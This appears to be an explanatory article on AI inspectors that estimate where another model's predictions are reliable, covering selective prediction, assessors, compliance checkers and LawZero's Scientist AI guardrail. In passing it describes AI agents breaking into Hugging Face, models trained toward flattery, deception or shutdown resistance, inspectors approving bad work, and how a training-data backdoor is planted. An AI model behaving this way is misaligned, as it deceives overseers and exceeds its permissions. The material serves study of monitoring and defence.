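# Using separate AI inspectors to find where a model's predictions are reliable

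## What it means to know where a model is reliable

An AI inspector is a system that examines another AI system, called the inspected model, and estimates where people can rely on its predictions. The inspected model might read X-rays, estimate the properties of a molecule or answer exam questions. The inspector estimates how likely the model is to be right about a given X-ray, molecule or question, and does not need to do the model's job itself.

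A complete answer from an inspector would be a reliability map, which gives the probability r(x) that the inspected model's prediction is correct for each input x. Many models always give the same answer to the same input, and that answer is either right or wrong, so r(x) describes a class of inputs. It is the share of correct predictions among all inputs that resemble x in the features the inspector can detect, such as blur in an image or a rare element in a molecule. Two inspectors that detect different features can therefore give different values of r(x) for the same input without either being mistaken.

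Average accuracy is the mean of r(x) over the test inputs. Many different maps have the same mean, so knowing the mean is not enough to recover the map. As *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, good average performance has limited value for users who cannot anticipate the failures.

### Six cars with the same average

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes predicting AI successes and failures as a separate research field, illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, A to F. All six have the same expected validity, 62.5%, where validity means how well a trip turns out, but they differ in when the bad trips happen. System A's results depend on how winding the road is, and an S-shaped curve in that variable predicts them well. System B's results depend on fog in the same way. For C and D, a predictor needs both variables. For E and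 F, no simple function of bends and fog predicts the results well, and there may be no pattern to find. A passenger of system A can therefore look at the route and decide to stay at home, while a passenger of system E knows only the average validity.

The paper turns the example into a measure by defining a system's unpredictability as the expected loss of the best predictor in a family with a limited budget (of data, computing power or input features). One suitable loss is the Brier score, (p − v)², where p is the predicted probability of success and v is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Unpredictability therefore depends on the family of predictors. System C, for example, is hard to predict from one variable but easy to predict from two. Some loss may also remain whatever the budget. If an event truly has a 70% chance of happening, the best possible predictor gives 0.7 every time and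 still has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A blurry map can therefore mean that the inspector is weak or that the outcomes are close to random given all the available information.

Predictability alone is not worth much, since a car that crashes on every trip is perfectly predictable. A simple model's failures are also not necessarily easy to predict. A classifier that gives every input the same label is as simple as a model can be, but predicting where it fails requires solving the original classification problem. A small inspector that needs little compute may therefore not always be enough to monitor a larger model, because the inspector may have to solve the whole problem itself when the inspected model is crude.

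### A worked example

Suppose a model is right on 768 of 800 ordinary test cases and 132 of 200 unusual ones, or 900 of 1,000 overall. If the reliability map distinguishes only between ordinary and unusual cases, it has two values, 0.96 and 0.66. Their weighted mean is the model's overall accuracy, 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.66 = 0.90.

All of these counts require ground truth, the correct answer for each case, which someone must know independently of both the model and the inspector. For a model that reads scans, ground truth can come from a biopsy but not from a second model's reading of the same scan.

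We can now add an inspector that accepts the model's predictions on ordinary cases and flags those on unusual cases as unreliable. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) defines coverage as (C + E)/N and selective risk as E/(C + E), where C and E are the numbers of right and wrong predictions accepted and N is the total number of cases. Coverage here is 800/1,000, or 80%. Selective risk, the error rate among accepted predictions, is 32/800, or 4%. An inspector that flags everything has zero coverage, and its selective risk is undefined because the formula would divide by zero.

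The 32 wrong predictions that the inspector does not flag are misses. The 132 right predictions that it flags are false alarms, and they make up about two thirds of its flags. Most flagged predictions in this example are therefore right, but somebody should still check them, because their error rate is 34%, compared with 4% for the rest.

This inspector sorts the cases perfectly. A real one will mistake some unusual cases for ordinary ones, and the damage depends on which ones it mistakes. Suppose it wrongly accepts 50 of the 200.

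| What the inspector accepts | Misses | False alarms | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 0 | 100% | 10% |
| The 800 ordinary cases | 32 | 132 | 80% | 4% |
| Those and 50 unusual cases, the model wrong on 17 of them | 49 | 99 | 85% | 5.8% |
| Those and 50 unusual cases, the model wrong on all 50 | 82 | 132 | 85% | 9.6% |

If the 50 confusions are a random draw from the unusual cases, the model is wrong on about 17 of them and selective risk rises to 5.8%. If the model is wrong on all 50, selective risk rises to 9.6%, almost the error rate with no inspector. Coverage is 85% either way, so a user who looked only at coverage would think the inspector had improved. Mistakes in the other direction do less harm. An inspector that flags a random tenth of the ordinary cases loses eight percentage points of coverage, but selective risk stays at 4%.

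Most inspectors produce a score, and the user picks a threshold for it. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose the threshold. The user can cap selective risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize selective risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, used the first method with image classifiers that reject inputs themselves, without a separate inspector. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they could guarantee an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability, at almost 60% coverage. A prediction counted as an error if the right label was missing from the classifier's five best guesses.

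### What a good score requires

A score that claims to be a probability should be calibrated, which means that about 80% of the predictions scored at 80% should be right. Calibration is necessary for a usable map but far from enough. If an inspector gave all 1,000 cases in the example a score of 90%, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its user would learn nothing new. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) calls the missing quality discrimination, a score's ability to separate successes from failures. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, so an inspector can improve its Brier score without becoming better calibrated.

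Many models already report their own confidence. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* grants that these self-estimates can be powerful predictors when they are well calibrated, but lists several drawbacks that favor building a separate system. The model has to run before it can produce a self-estimate. It can draw only on its own training data, whereas an outside predictor can also use the results of other systems on the same task. Training a model to report its uncertainty well can also conflict with training it to perform its task well. One kind of separate inspector is the assessor, a model that learns from records of another model's successes and failures.

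Any such score applies to the kind of data used to compute it. Distribution shift is a change between those data and the data the system now receives. For example, the inspector described earlier, which mistakes a quarter of unusual cases for ordinary ones, might be used where half of all cases are unusual. Out of 2,000 cases, it would accept 1,000 ordinary ones with 40 errors and 250 unusual ones with about 85 errors. Its selective risk would rise from 5.8% to 10% solely because the mix of cases had changed. A shift can also change where the model is reliable. If new equipment lowers the model's accuracy on ordinary cases, for instance, even perfectly separating ordinary cases from unusual ones doesn't protect against the added errors.

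Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested how a change in the mix of questions affects three language models answering multiple-choice questions. The standard method uses questions with known answers to choose a confidence threshold that should keep errors among the answered questions within a fixed limit. When the mix of question groups shifted, errors exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Setting a separate threshold for each group eliminated the observed violations for two of the three models on one of the two question sets, but it reduced coverage, the share of questions the model answered, by 22 to 37 percentage points.

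What an inspector can learn also depends on its access to the model. With black-box access, it sees only the model's inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with white-box access to the model's internal workings and "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data and documentation. It argues that black-box tests are unreliable at finding failures that typical test sets do not contain, such as those an attacker provokes with specially built inputs, and that the results depend heavily on which queries the evaluator thought of. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, since it gives concrete evidence about the specific system and works for any type of model. These positions are compatible, because an inspector can map a model's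 reliability from inputs and outcomes alone, but the quality of that map depends on which cases were chosen for testing.

### Three jobs for an inspector

People want quite different things from an inspector, and success at one job is easy to take for success at another.

An inspector's narrowest job is to decide whether to accept the model's answer in a single case. It can decide before the model runs or after seeing the output. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes the later decision as easier, especially on matters of safety, though it requires running the model first.

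Another task is to mark out in advance a region where a system may be used. For example, one system may drive on straight roads in any weather, and another on any road without fog. The same paper calls such a region a validity envelope and defines it as the largest part of the input distribution on which expected validity is at least some level ω and the predictor's loss is at most some level σ. Because expected validity is an average, the envelope can hide the differences between groups that the map was meant to show. In the worked example, with ω at 90% and a lenient σ, the envelope contains all 1,000 cases because their average validity is 90%, even though the average for the unusual cases is only 66%. It is safer to apply the requirement to every recognisable group within the region.

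The broadest job is to certify a whole system, with one verdict for all its uses. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary standard, defines conformity assessment as a demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled, and gives testing, inspection and certification separate entries. Acceptance sampling is a similar process used in manufacturing. The US military applied it to bullets in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, so testers tried a random sample and used the results to accept or reject the whole lot. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* stresses that the main purpose is to decide whether to accept the lot, not to estimate its quality. A pass gives even less information than a quality estimate about where a model is reliable.

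The model in the example could earn a certificate that requires 88% accuracy on this mix of cases, and its ordinary cases could qualify as a region with an accuracy floor of 95%. Neither result helps find the 32 ordinary cases that the model gets wrong. To find them, an inspector has to judge individual predictions, using more information than whether a case is ordinary.

### What quality control consists of

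OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the intergovernmental body for legal metrology, describes checking a manufactured part as measuring a property, then comparing the result with a requirement, then deciding what to do. This requires a specification, a measuring instrument of known error, and a rule for rejection, each of which has a counterpart in AI inspection.

A specification sets limits on a property. For example, it might allow a sample of waste water to contain at most 10 nanograms of dissolved mercury per litre. For a model's predictions, a specification might be "accept a prediction only where r(x) is at least 95%". Measurement cannot determine what that threshold should be. OIML treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of getting it wrong.

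An AI inspector's error can be measured by running it on cases with known correct answers, just as a laboratory measures a gauge's error against a reference standard. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) proposes software "Inspectors" that check AI systems against legal rules, and proposes testing them this way on both compliant and non-compliant systems. Its measures include precision, the share of flagged items that are faulty, and recall, the share of faulty items that are flagged. The perfect sorter in the worked example has a precision of 34% (68 of 200) and a recall of 68% (68 of 100).

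The rule for rejection has to allow for the instrument's error. If a factory accepts every part that measures within the limit, the chance of a wrong decision can reach 50% for a part very close to the limit. The usual remedy is a guard band, a margin between the specified limit and the stricter limit the factory uses for acceptance. With a margin of two standard uncertainties and normally distributed error, the chance of accepting a particular bad part is at most 2.3%. In the example, the floor is 95% and the inspector's estimates have an uncertainty of one percentage point, so it should accept only cases it estimates at 97% or more. It then rejects the ordinary cases, which meet the specification at 96%, and coverage drops to zero. A more precise inspector would accept them, and precision depends partly on the number of test cases.

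The margin can also go the other way. Police with a radar gun that has a relative uncertainty of 2% must read about 107 km/h before they can be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100. Which way to lean depends on who pays for the mistake. OIML calls the probability of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and that of rejecting a good one the producer's risk; they correspond to misses and false alarms. (The guide also gives "false positive" as a name for accepting a bad item. In the language of alarms a false positive is the opposite error, a needless flag.)

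The correspondence is only approximate. The guide assumes that the property has an essentially unique true value and that the measurement has been corrected for every known systematic error. But the value of r(x) depends on which features the inspector sees, and an inspector trained on the same data as the model may have systematic errors that nobody has noticed. A steel block also stays nearly the same length when it moves to another factory, whereas a model's 96% accuracy on ordinary cases may not hold at another hospital, so the inspector's own error has to be measured again there.

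## The proposals for AI inspectors, from 2016 to 2026

### AI Guardians

The proposals begin in 2016 with Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist, and his son Oren, a computer scientist who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They were worried about machines breaking the law. In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016) and, at greater length, in *Keeping AI Legal* (2016), they proposed dividing AI into operational programs, which drive cars or grant loans, and oversight programs, which examine the operational ones and keep them within the law. They called the oversight programs AI Guardians.

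Etzioni and Etzioni thought human auditors, inspectors and police could not do this work unaided. Many programs keep learning after their release, so a self-driving car that obeyed the speed limit in testing may later copy nearby drivers who speed. Nobody can follow such changes in real time. The programs are also opaque, because companies keep the code secret, most people could not read it anyway, and machine learning can make a system unreadable even to its own programmers. They added that a Guardian would need a tiny fraction of the time and money a human reviewer needs, and would have no motive to misuse the private data and trade secrets it saw.

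An investigation in 2026 supports their point about human limits. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the evaluation group METR had to examine about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments from the agents' message board. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). As Hall and Thompson recount in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), METR gave much of the reading to AI agents and spent roughly $400,000 on it. A small team could not have read that much in the time available. But METR reported that its AI helpers were often unreliable, and the investigators finished with doubts about whether the helpers' account was true.

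The two articles describe several kinds of Guardian.

| Program | What it examines | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Interrogator | The cause of a past event, such as a series of drone crashes | The drones' buyer, or a court, learns whether to blame sabotage, the design or the AI |
| Auditor | A system's recommendations, such as treatment advice in intensive care or investment tips | The hospital or customer learns whether the advice was sound or served the seller |
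| Monitor | A learning system at work, such as a self-driving car | The Monitor keeps the car from learning to break the law |
| Inspector | AI programs that protect computer networks | The Inspector reports break-ins and follows up the response |
| Enforcer | Repeated failures, such as a military contractor that hackers keep breaching | The Enforcer warns the contractor, then alerts its clients or suspends its clearance |

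A sixth kind, the ethics bot, infers a person's moral preferences from past behavior and passes them as instructions to that person's car or financial software, but it doesn't inspect anything. Most of the others look for lawbreaking or bad faith. The hospital's Auditor comes closest to mapping where a system is reliable, because it has to check whether the system's advice is good.

The Interrogator has the hardest task. In the main example in *Keeping AI Legal*, a bank has stipulated that its loan software must not use race or a stand-in for race, such as a zip code. Rejected Black applicants then show a court that the bank lent to white applicants whose credit scores were no better than theirs. The court has to decide whether the bank secretly told the programmers to use race or whether the software picked it up from the data. The article argues that no human expert can tell, because the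 software keeps no record of the steps behind its decisions. But an AI program would lack those records too, and the loan software may contain no evidence of what the bank's managers intended.

### Auditable AI

An inspector can partly make up for missing records by experimenting. Oren Etzioni and the data scientist Michael Li proposed this approach in a 2019 *Wired* article, *High Stakes AI Decisions Need to be Automatically Audited*. They called AI "auditable" if an outside program can query it with hypothetical cases. The auditor needs only black-box access, and its findings go to whoever ordered the audit.

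In the bank's case, an auditor could submit 10,000 pairs of invented applications, identical except for the applicant's neighborhood, and count the pairs in which only one application is approved. If there are 300 such pairs, the software is using neighborhood, even if the bank denies it. The court would still have to look for intent in the bank's instructions and correspondence.

Hypothetical cases also lack a ground truth, because nobody knows whether an invented applicant would have repaid the loan. A split pair shows that the software is inconsistent, but not which answer was right. Such queries can expose a forbidden influence on a model's decisions, but they can't measure the model's accuracy, so they aren't enough to fill in a reliability map.

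### How clever a Guardian has to be

According to *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, a Guardian can be less intelligent than the system it oversees, as long as that system cannot outwit it. Similarly, a household circuit breaker is far simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects, yet it is reliable, and a person can trip it in an emergency.

The comparison works better for a car's speed than for intensive-care advice. A circuit breaker and a speed monitor each compare one measured quantity with a fixed limit, but no single measurement identifies bad advice, and judging advice may take as much medical knowledge as giving it. Etzioni and Etzioni expected that Guardians would have to become smarter as operational programs improved. Simple guards can also cause problems, and both articles mention drivers' complaints that automatic emergency brakes raise false alarms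 and that the sudden stops endanger other cars.

Etzioni and Etzioni admit that they have no new answer to the old question of who guards the guardians. They want people to have the final say, with an off switch for every operational and oversight program. A driver could avoid the car's Monitor by not using the car, but could not disable the Monitor and keep driving. An off switch helps only if people know when to press it, though, and these people could not check the operational program without help. They could still test the Guardian. *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* suggests collecting legal and ethical dilemmas, labelled with the desired outcomes, as training data. Researchers could hold some of these back and measure how often a Guardian gets them wrong.

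### The AI model inspector

In *AI Maintenance* (2023), Pin-Yu Chen and Payel Das of IBM describe in more detail how an inspection would work. They argue that AI models should be inspected and repaired regularly, as cars are. Their "AI model inspector" examines robustness, or how well a model performs on inputs that differ from its training data or that an attacker has designed to fool it.

The model's owner gives the inspector the model, some data, or both, and answers questions about how the model was trained, where it is used, how much outsiders can learn about it, and which failures would be worst. The inspector chooses its tests accordingly.

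Passive evaluation means running the model on a fixed, representative set of cases with known answers and counting the errors. Active probing means generating new cases during the test to look for failures. With an image classifier, for example, the inspector might alter a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, keep the alteration if it lowers the model's probability for the right label, and repeat until the predicted label changes. This works even with black-box access, because the inspector needs only the model's predictions to choose the next alteration.

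Suppose a classifier labels 97% of test photographs correctly, but the inspector can make it mislabel 60% of them by altering them invisibly. A user can expect about 97% accuracy on photographs like those in the test set, but an attacker could cause errors on at least 60% of them, and possibly more with a longer search.

The inspector then computes statistics that help tell sound models from faulty ones, and diagnoses the fault. It makes the repair itself, by further training or by adding or replacing a component, then runs the same tests again and returns the repaired model to its owner. Chen and Das want the testing and repair to continue throughout the model's life, because a repaired model can break again.

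The first case study is a backdoor, a hidden fault that an attacker plants through the training data. The attacker might add a small yellow square to some pictures of stop signs and label them as speed-limit signs. A model trained on these pictures reads ordinary stop signs correctly, but reads any stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign. Passive evaluation will not find the fault, because none of the test pictures contains the square. The inspector instead runs a detector that examines the trained network and needs as little as one clean example per class. For convolutional networks, a common type of image model, the detector can work with no data. If it finds a backdoor, the inspector removes the backdoor by fine-tuning the model.

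In the second case study, on anomalous inputs, the inspector judges one input at a time. It can measure how similar the input is to the training data in the model's internal representation, use knowledge of the domain, or look facts up in a database. As an example of domain knowledge, an earlier study used the characteristic dependence between one moment and the next in natural speech to detect recordings doctored to fool speech recognition. The inspector filters out the inputs it finds anomalous and can use them to strengthen the model.

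Like the inspector in the worked example, this second one flags unusual cases, and it has the same weakness. The model can be right on an unusual input and wrong on an ordinary one, so even a perfect anomaly detector would raise false alarms and miss some errors.

Chen and Das also define six levels of robustness, modelled on the levels of driving automation.

| Level | What the model withstands |
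|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond what standard training provides |
| 1 | Natural changes in the data, such as traffic signs against a different sky |
| 2 | The worst case of a single risk, such as altered inputs |
| 3 | Several selected risks |
| 4 | All known risks together |
| 5 | Risks judged by human values and feedback, with new protections added automatically |

A fixed test set can probably establish level 1. From level 2 upward, the inspector has to probe the model actively, because worst cases rarely turn up by chance. The higher levels depend on what researchers know at the time, so a model could lose level 4 when somebody publishes a new attack, even if the model hasn't changed. The levels also give little information about where a model is reliable, because they cover kinds of risk but not kinds of input.

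The pipeline is a concept, and its two case studies combine detectors and repairs from earlier papers. If the inspector retrains the model on the failures it found and then repeats the same tests, the model may pass because it has learned those particular cases. Testing it on new cases would show whether the repair works more widely.

### Inspectors that call for repairs

In other proposals, the inspector also corrects the errors it finds. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) studied groups of language-model agents that divide a task among themselves. Its Inspector is an additional agent that intercepts every message between the others, checks it for errors and passes on a corrected version. A second method, the Challenger, changes the agents' instructions so they can dispute one another's results. In one system, the two methods together recovered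 96.4% of the performance lost to faulty agents.

That recovery is striking, but the figure combines the Inspector's contribution with the Challenger's. The experimenters also planted the faults, which may be easier to spot than errors agents make naturally. Most such systems run all their agents on the same language model, so an Inspector built the same way may share the errors it is supposed to catch. The Inspector also rewrites messages without reporting on them, so nobody learns which agents are unreliable or when.

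*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* separates finding faults from repairing them. If its Inspector finds that an AI system breaks a regulation such as the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, it sends a diagnosis to a second program, the Mechanic, which can edit data, retrain models and amend documents. The Inspector then checks the system again, and the two programs repeat this cycle until the system passes. A controlling program runs the checks routinely and watches for endless loops, in which the Mechanic keeps making repairs that the Inspector keeps rejecting. If that happens, it might pause the AI system.

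Bill Marino and Nicholas Lane, who wrote the proposal, argue, as the Etzionis did, that people cannot keep up. A modern system may contain dozens of models from different suppliers, and it may have changed by the time a human assessor finishes. They also cite an estimate that compliance with the EU AI Act alone could account for up to 17% of an AI system's cost.

In their account, a good Inspector needs current information on everything relevant to the law, including the system's intended use, training data and logs. If the information comes from an outside supplier, the Inspector must also be able to verify it, sometimes without seeing the data themselves, which is a problem researchers have not yet solved. The Inspector's output has to be specific enough to act on, so "non-compliant" or a single overall score is too vague. The Mechanic needs details such as which dataset has too many errors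 and which provision of the law that violates. Inspection also has to be fast, or the system will have changed by the time the Inspector reports.

Accuracy, precision and recall measure whether the Inspector's verdicts are right. In this proposal, a positive result is a finding of compliance, so a "false positive" is a faulty system that the Inspector passes, which is a miss. Precision is the share of passed systems that comply, or one minus selective risk, and recall is the share of compliant systems that pass. Under this convention, the perfect sorter in the worked example has a precision of 96% (768 of 800) and a recall of 85% (768 of 900). When we counted flags as positive results, the same inspector had a precision of 34% and a recall of 68%.

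Marino and Lane prioritize precision because passing a non-compliant system can lead to penalties and harm. But an Inspector can have high precision without catching any non-compliant systems. If 95 of 100 test systems comply, an Inspector that passes all 100 has 95% precision and 100% recall. A tester would need to include many non-compliant systems and report the share of them that the Inspector passes.

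The proposed test set consists of snapshots, each containing a system's data, models, code, documents and logs at one moment, with a diagnosis by human experts as ground truth. To test whether an Inspector's diagnoses are specific enough, the testers would give them to a proven Mechanic and have a proven Inspector examine the repaired system. The design is sensible, but its first users would have no proven Inspector. Human experts could take its place, but they would be slower, and the scheme is meant to provide speed. The experts may also disagree. Marino and Lane concede that there are no agreed tests for concepts such as bias, and that the scheme loses some of its value if compliance has real gray areas.

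A regulator or auditing firm might run the Inspector while the developer kept control of the Mechanic. The developer would then face an outside check without letting outsiders alter its system. But an outside Inspector may not have enough access to write a useful diagnosis.

Secrecy is an even greater obstacle between states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers using AI auditors to check a country's or company's claims about its AI development. Unlike software whose tests are all fixed in advance, an AI auditor could design new tests based on what it had just found. Its operators could also erase its memory of confidential information afterwards, which is impossible with a human auditor. This is one way AI overseers could be discreet, as the Etzionis hoped. But it is unclear when AI agents will be capable and reliable enough, and the paper conservatively plans for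 the possibility that neither human nor AI auditors will be available.

### Scientist AI as a guardrail

All these proposals assume that the inspector reports honestly. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, doubts that systems built like today's leading models can be trusted to do so. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build a different kind of inspector, which he calls Scientist AI. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the Canadian and German governments have since put in 300 million Canadian dollars, partly to pay for computing power.

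Current training may give a model goals that nobody intended. Language models first learn to imitate human text, whose authors wanted to persuade, sell or win, and then learn to produce answers that users approve of. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) warns that this can lead to flattery and, in worse cases, to deception or resistance to shutdown. An inspector with these tendencies might approve bad work to please people.

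*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a system with a generator that proposes hypotheses and arguments and an estimator that assigns probabilities to statements. The generator is allowed to produce misleading arguments, as long as the estimator judges them neutrally. The design borrows from mathematical proof systems, in which a limited but trustworthy verifier can benefit from a powerful prover's advice without trusting it.

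Two features of the training are supposed to keep the estimator neutral. The first, contextualization, labels each claim in the training text with its source. If somebody flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat them. The estimator would learn only that many people had made the claim, and would have to infer from other evidence whether it was true.

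The second feature is consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards the estimator for the effects of its answers on the world. This matters because predictions can change what they predict. Let f(q) be the probability of a bank run if the estimator publicly announces the probability q. An accurate announcement satisfies q = f(q), and this equation may have several solutions. If people stay calm at 5% and panic at 90%, both forecasts can be accurate, and an estimator that chose between them would in effect be choosing how likely a run is. To avoid this, the designers propose training it on hypothetical questions of the form "how likely would a run be if you announced q?", for many values of q. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that ensuring accurate answers remains an open problem.

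As a guardrail, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an action proposed by another AI system causes harm, and block the action if the estimate is above a threshold. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* names Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as examples of systems the guardrail might monitor, and reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

The threshold would often have to be very low. Suppose that blocking a harmless action causes a loss of 1 and allowing a harmful one causes a loss of 1,000. If p is the probability of harm, allowing the action has an expected loss of 1,000p and blocking it 1 − p, so blocking is better once p exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The estimator then has to distinguish a risk of 0.05% from one of 0.2%, and good calibration around 80% doesn't help with that. Small risks also accumulate over many actions. An agent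 that takes 10,000 actions, each with a 0.05% chance of harm, stays below the threshold every time and causes about five harmful events.

The same estimator could in principle produce a reliability map. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that Bengio intends it to estimate the probability that an answer is correct, which is what an inspector of predictions needs. It also reports that he told *The Guardian* the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. That contradicts the circuit-breaker argument, but he is probably right for his purpose. A guard can be simple if it only has to stop a car from exceeding 100 km/h, but an agent that conceals its aims does not exceed any simple limit, so catching it takes some understanding of what it is doing.

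LawZero's July 2026 paper argues mathematically that, under stated conditions, its method is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. To cause serious harm, the system would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers, and the training does not encourage this. The argument addresses whether the estimator would mislead its users on purpose, but an honest estimator can still be wrong, and experiments are needed to measure how often. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as still under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale.

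### Deming's objection

The oldest objection to inspectors comes from manufacturing. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control in Japan from 1950, held that inspection comes too late, because the factory has already made the bad part by the time an inspector finds it. The next part will be no better unless somebody improves the process. He therefore argued that manufacturers should build quality in instead of depending on mass inspection.

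A post on Futurium, a European Commission website, applies this to AI. It compares the usual ways of correcting a model's behavior to tightening the check at the end of a production line when the defects arise earlier. It describes each as necessary, but recommends that developers work on the model's internal representations and make the model stable during training.

The worked example partly supports Deming's view. Flagging the unusual cases lowered selective risk, but the model made as many errors as before, and the inspector withheld many correct predictions along with the wrong ones. Only a better model could have reduced the errors and kept the coverage. Chen and Das's repair stage and the Mechanic are partly consistent with Deming's view, because they use the inspector's findings to change the model.

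But that advice is for the model's maker, and many of the people who need an inspector only buy the model. The company in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* that bought several hundred drones cannot redesign the software that flies them. A hospital cannot retrain a model that its supplier sells as a finished product, and it will rarely have the access to the model's internals that the Futurium post's remedy requires. An inspector helps the hospital decide whether to buy the model, which patients to use it for and which of its predictions a doctor should check. A large hospital group could also press the supplier for a better model, and would make a stronger case with a list of the failures it had found.

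Building quality in is also difficult with AI because the maker does not control everything that determines quality. Distribution shift can make a model unreliable after delivery, and a model that keeps learning can develop new faults. Although inspection comes after training, a fast enough inspector can still check a prediction before anyone acts on it.

Deming's principle does apply to the inspector itself. LawZero is trying to build honesty into Scientist AI from the start because it does not expect that it could add honesty later by checking. A hospital that bought the finished guardrail could not rebuild it and would have to test it on the hospital's own cases, just as with the original model.

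## Models trained to predict another model's errors

A hospital that tests a model on its own patients has a record of which cases the model got right and which it got wrong. An assessor is a separate model trained on such a record to estimate whether the first model will succeed on an untested case. This is the most direct way to fill in a reliability map.

### How to build an assessor

The developer first runs the inspected model on many tasks with known answers and marks each result as a success or a failure. The developer then describes each task by features, such as its length or the knowledge it requires, and fits a statistical model, called an assessor, that predicts the probability of success from these features. The assessor can then make a prediction for a new task from its features alone, without running the inspected model.

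*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls the model's own task the base problem and the assessor's task the "alt" problem. If s is the model and i is a task, the base problem is to produce the output s(i). The alt problem is to estimate p̂(V | i, s, u), the probability of each level of validity V given the task, the model and the user u. The difficulty of the alt problem is the system's unpredictability, which the paper writes as Q:

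Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)]

Here F_b is the limited family of predictors, S is the loss, v is the actual validity, and E is the average over the tasks, models and users expected in practice. If the model is GPT-4 and the only user is Alice, Q is the lowest average loss that any predictor in F_b can reach on the questions Alice asks. A badly trained assessor will have a higher average loss than Q.

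Suppose a phone company uses a language model to answer billing questions. The company tests the model on 400 questions and notes whether each one needs arithmetic and whether it needs a long document.

| What the question needs | Questions | Right answers | Assessor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 98 | 98% |
| Arithmetic | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| A long document | 100 | 88 | 88% |
| Both | 100 | 40 | 40% |

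The simplest assessor finds the row that matches a new question and gives that row's success rate as its estimate. An assessor that always gave the overall rate, 79%, would have a Brier score of 0.166. Using only the arithmetic feature lowers the score to 0.146, and using both features lowers it to 0.114. If the company accepts only answers with an estimate of at least 85%, it accepts those in the first three rows, which gives a coverage of 75% and a selective risk of 8% (24 errors in 300 accepted answers).

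A developer should measure these figures on fresh questions, because an assessor tends to perform better on the records it learned from. A lookup table becomes useless when there are many features. With 18 features at six levels each, it would have about 100 trillion rows, nearly all empty. Developers therefore use methods that pool similar cases, such as the random forest, which averages the estimates of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the records by a series of yes-or-no questions about the features.

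The usual measure of an assessor's discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The billing assessor gets 0.83. For calibration, researchers often use the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between predicted and observed success rates after the predictions are sorted into bins.

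A few well-chosen features can predict a model's errors almost as well as a full set. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recounts work by Burnell and others on the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which software agents navigate simulated arenas to reach rewards. Predicting every result from the overall success rate gave a Brier score of 0.248, where lower is better. Using each agent's own success rate gave 0.176. Adding three features of the task (the size of the reward, the distance and the y-position) reduced the score to 0.154, and using every available feature reduced it only to 0.148. Most of the gain came from knowing which agent was playing. An agent called Sparklemotion succeeded more often than one called Juohmaru but was much harder to predict, so a cautious user might choose Juohmaru.

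### Easy questions

An assessor could use a question's difficulty to help predict whether a model will answer it correctly. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and others reported that the GPT and LLaMA models they tested made more mistakes on questions that people rated as harder. But the models also made mistakes on easy questions, and the researchers found no range of easy questions where users could rely on them without an assessor.

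*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that human ratings of difficulty still predicted performance well. But people used this information poorly when they had to spot and reject wrong answers themselves. An assessor can use difficulty to predict errors more consistently than a person can. It needs more detail than a single rating, though, because a question can be hard in several ways, and a model may perform well on some of them and badly on others.

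### Eighteen scales of difficulty

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) split difficulty into 18 scales. Their method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), gives each scale a written rubric that runs from 0, for no demand, to 5+, with three example questions for every level.

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities (11) | Attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, learning and abstraction, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one knows, modelling other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning |
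| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences, formal sciences, natural sciences, social sciences and humanities, everyday knowledge |
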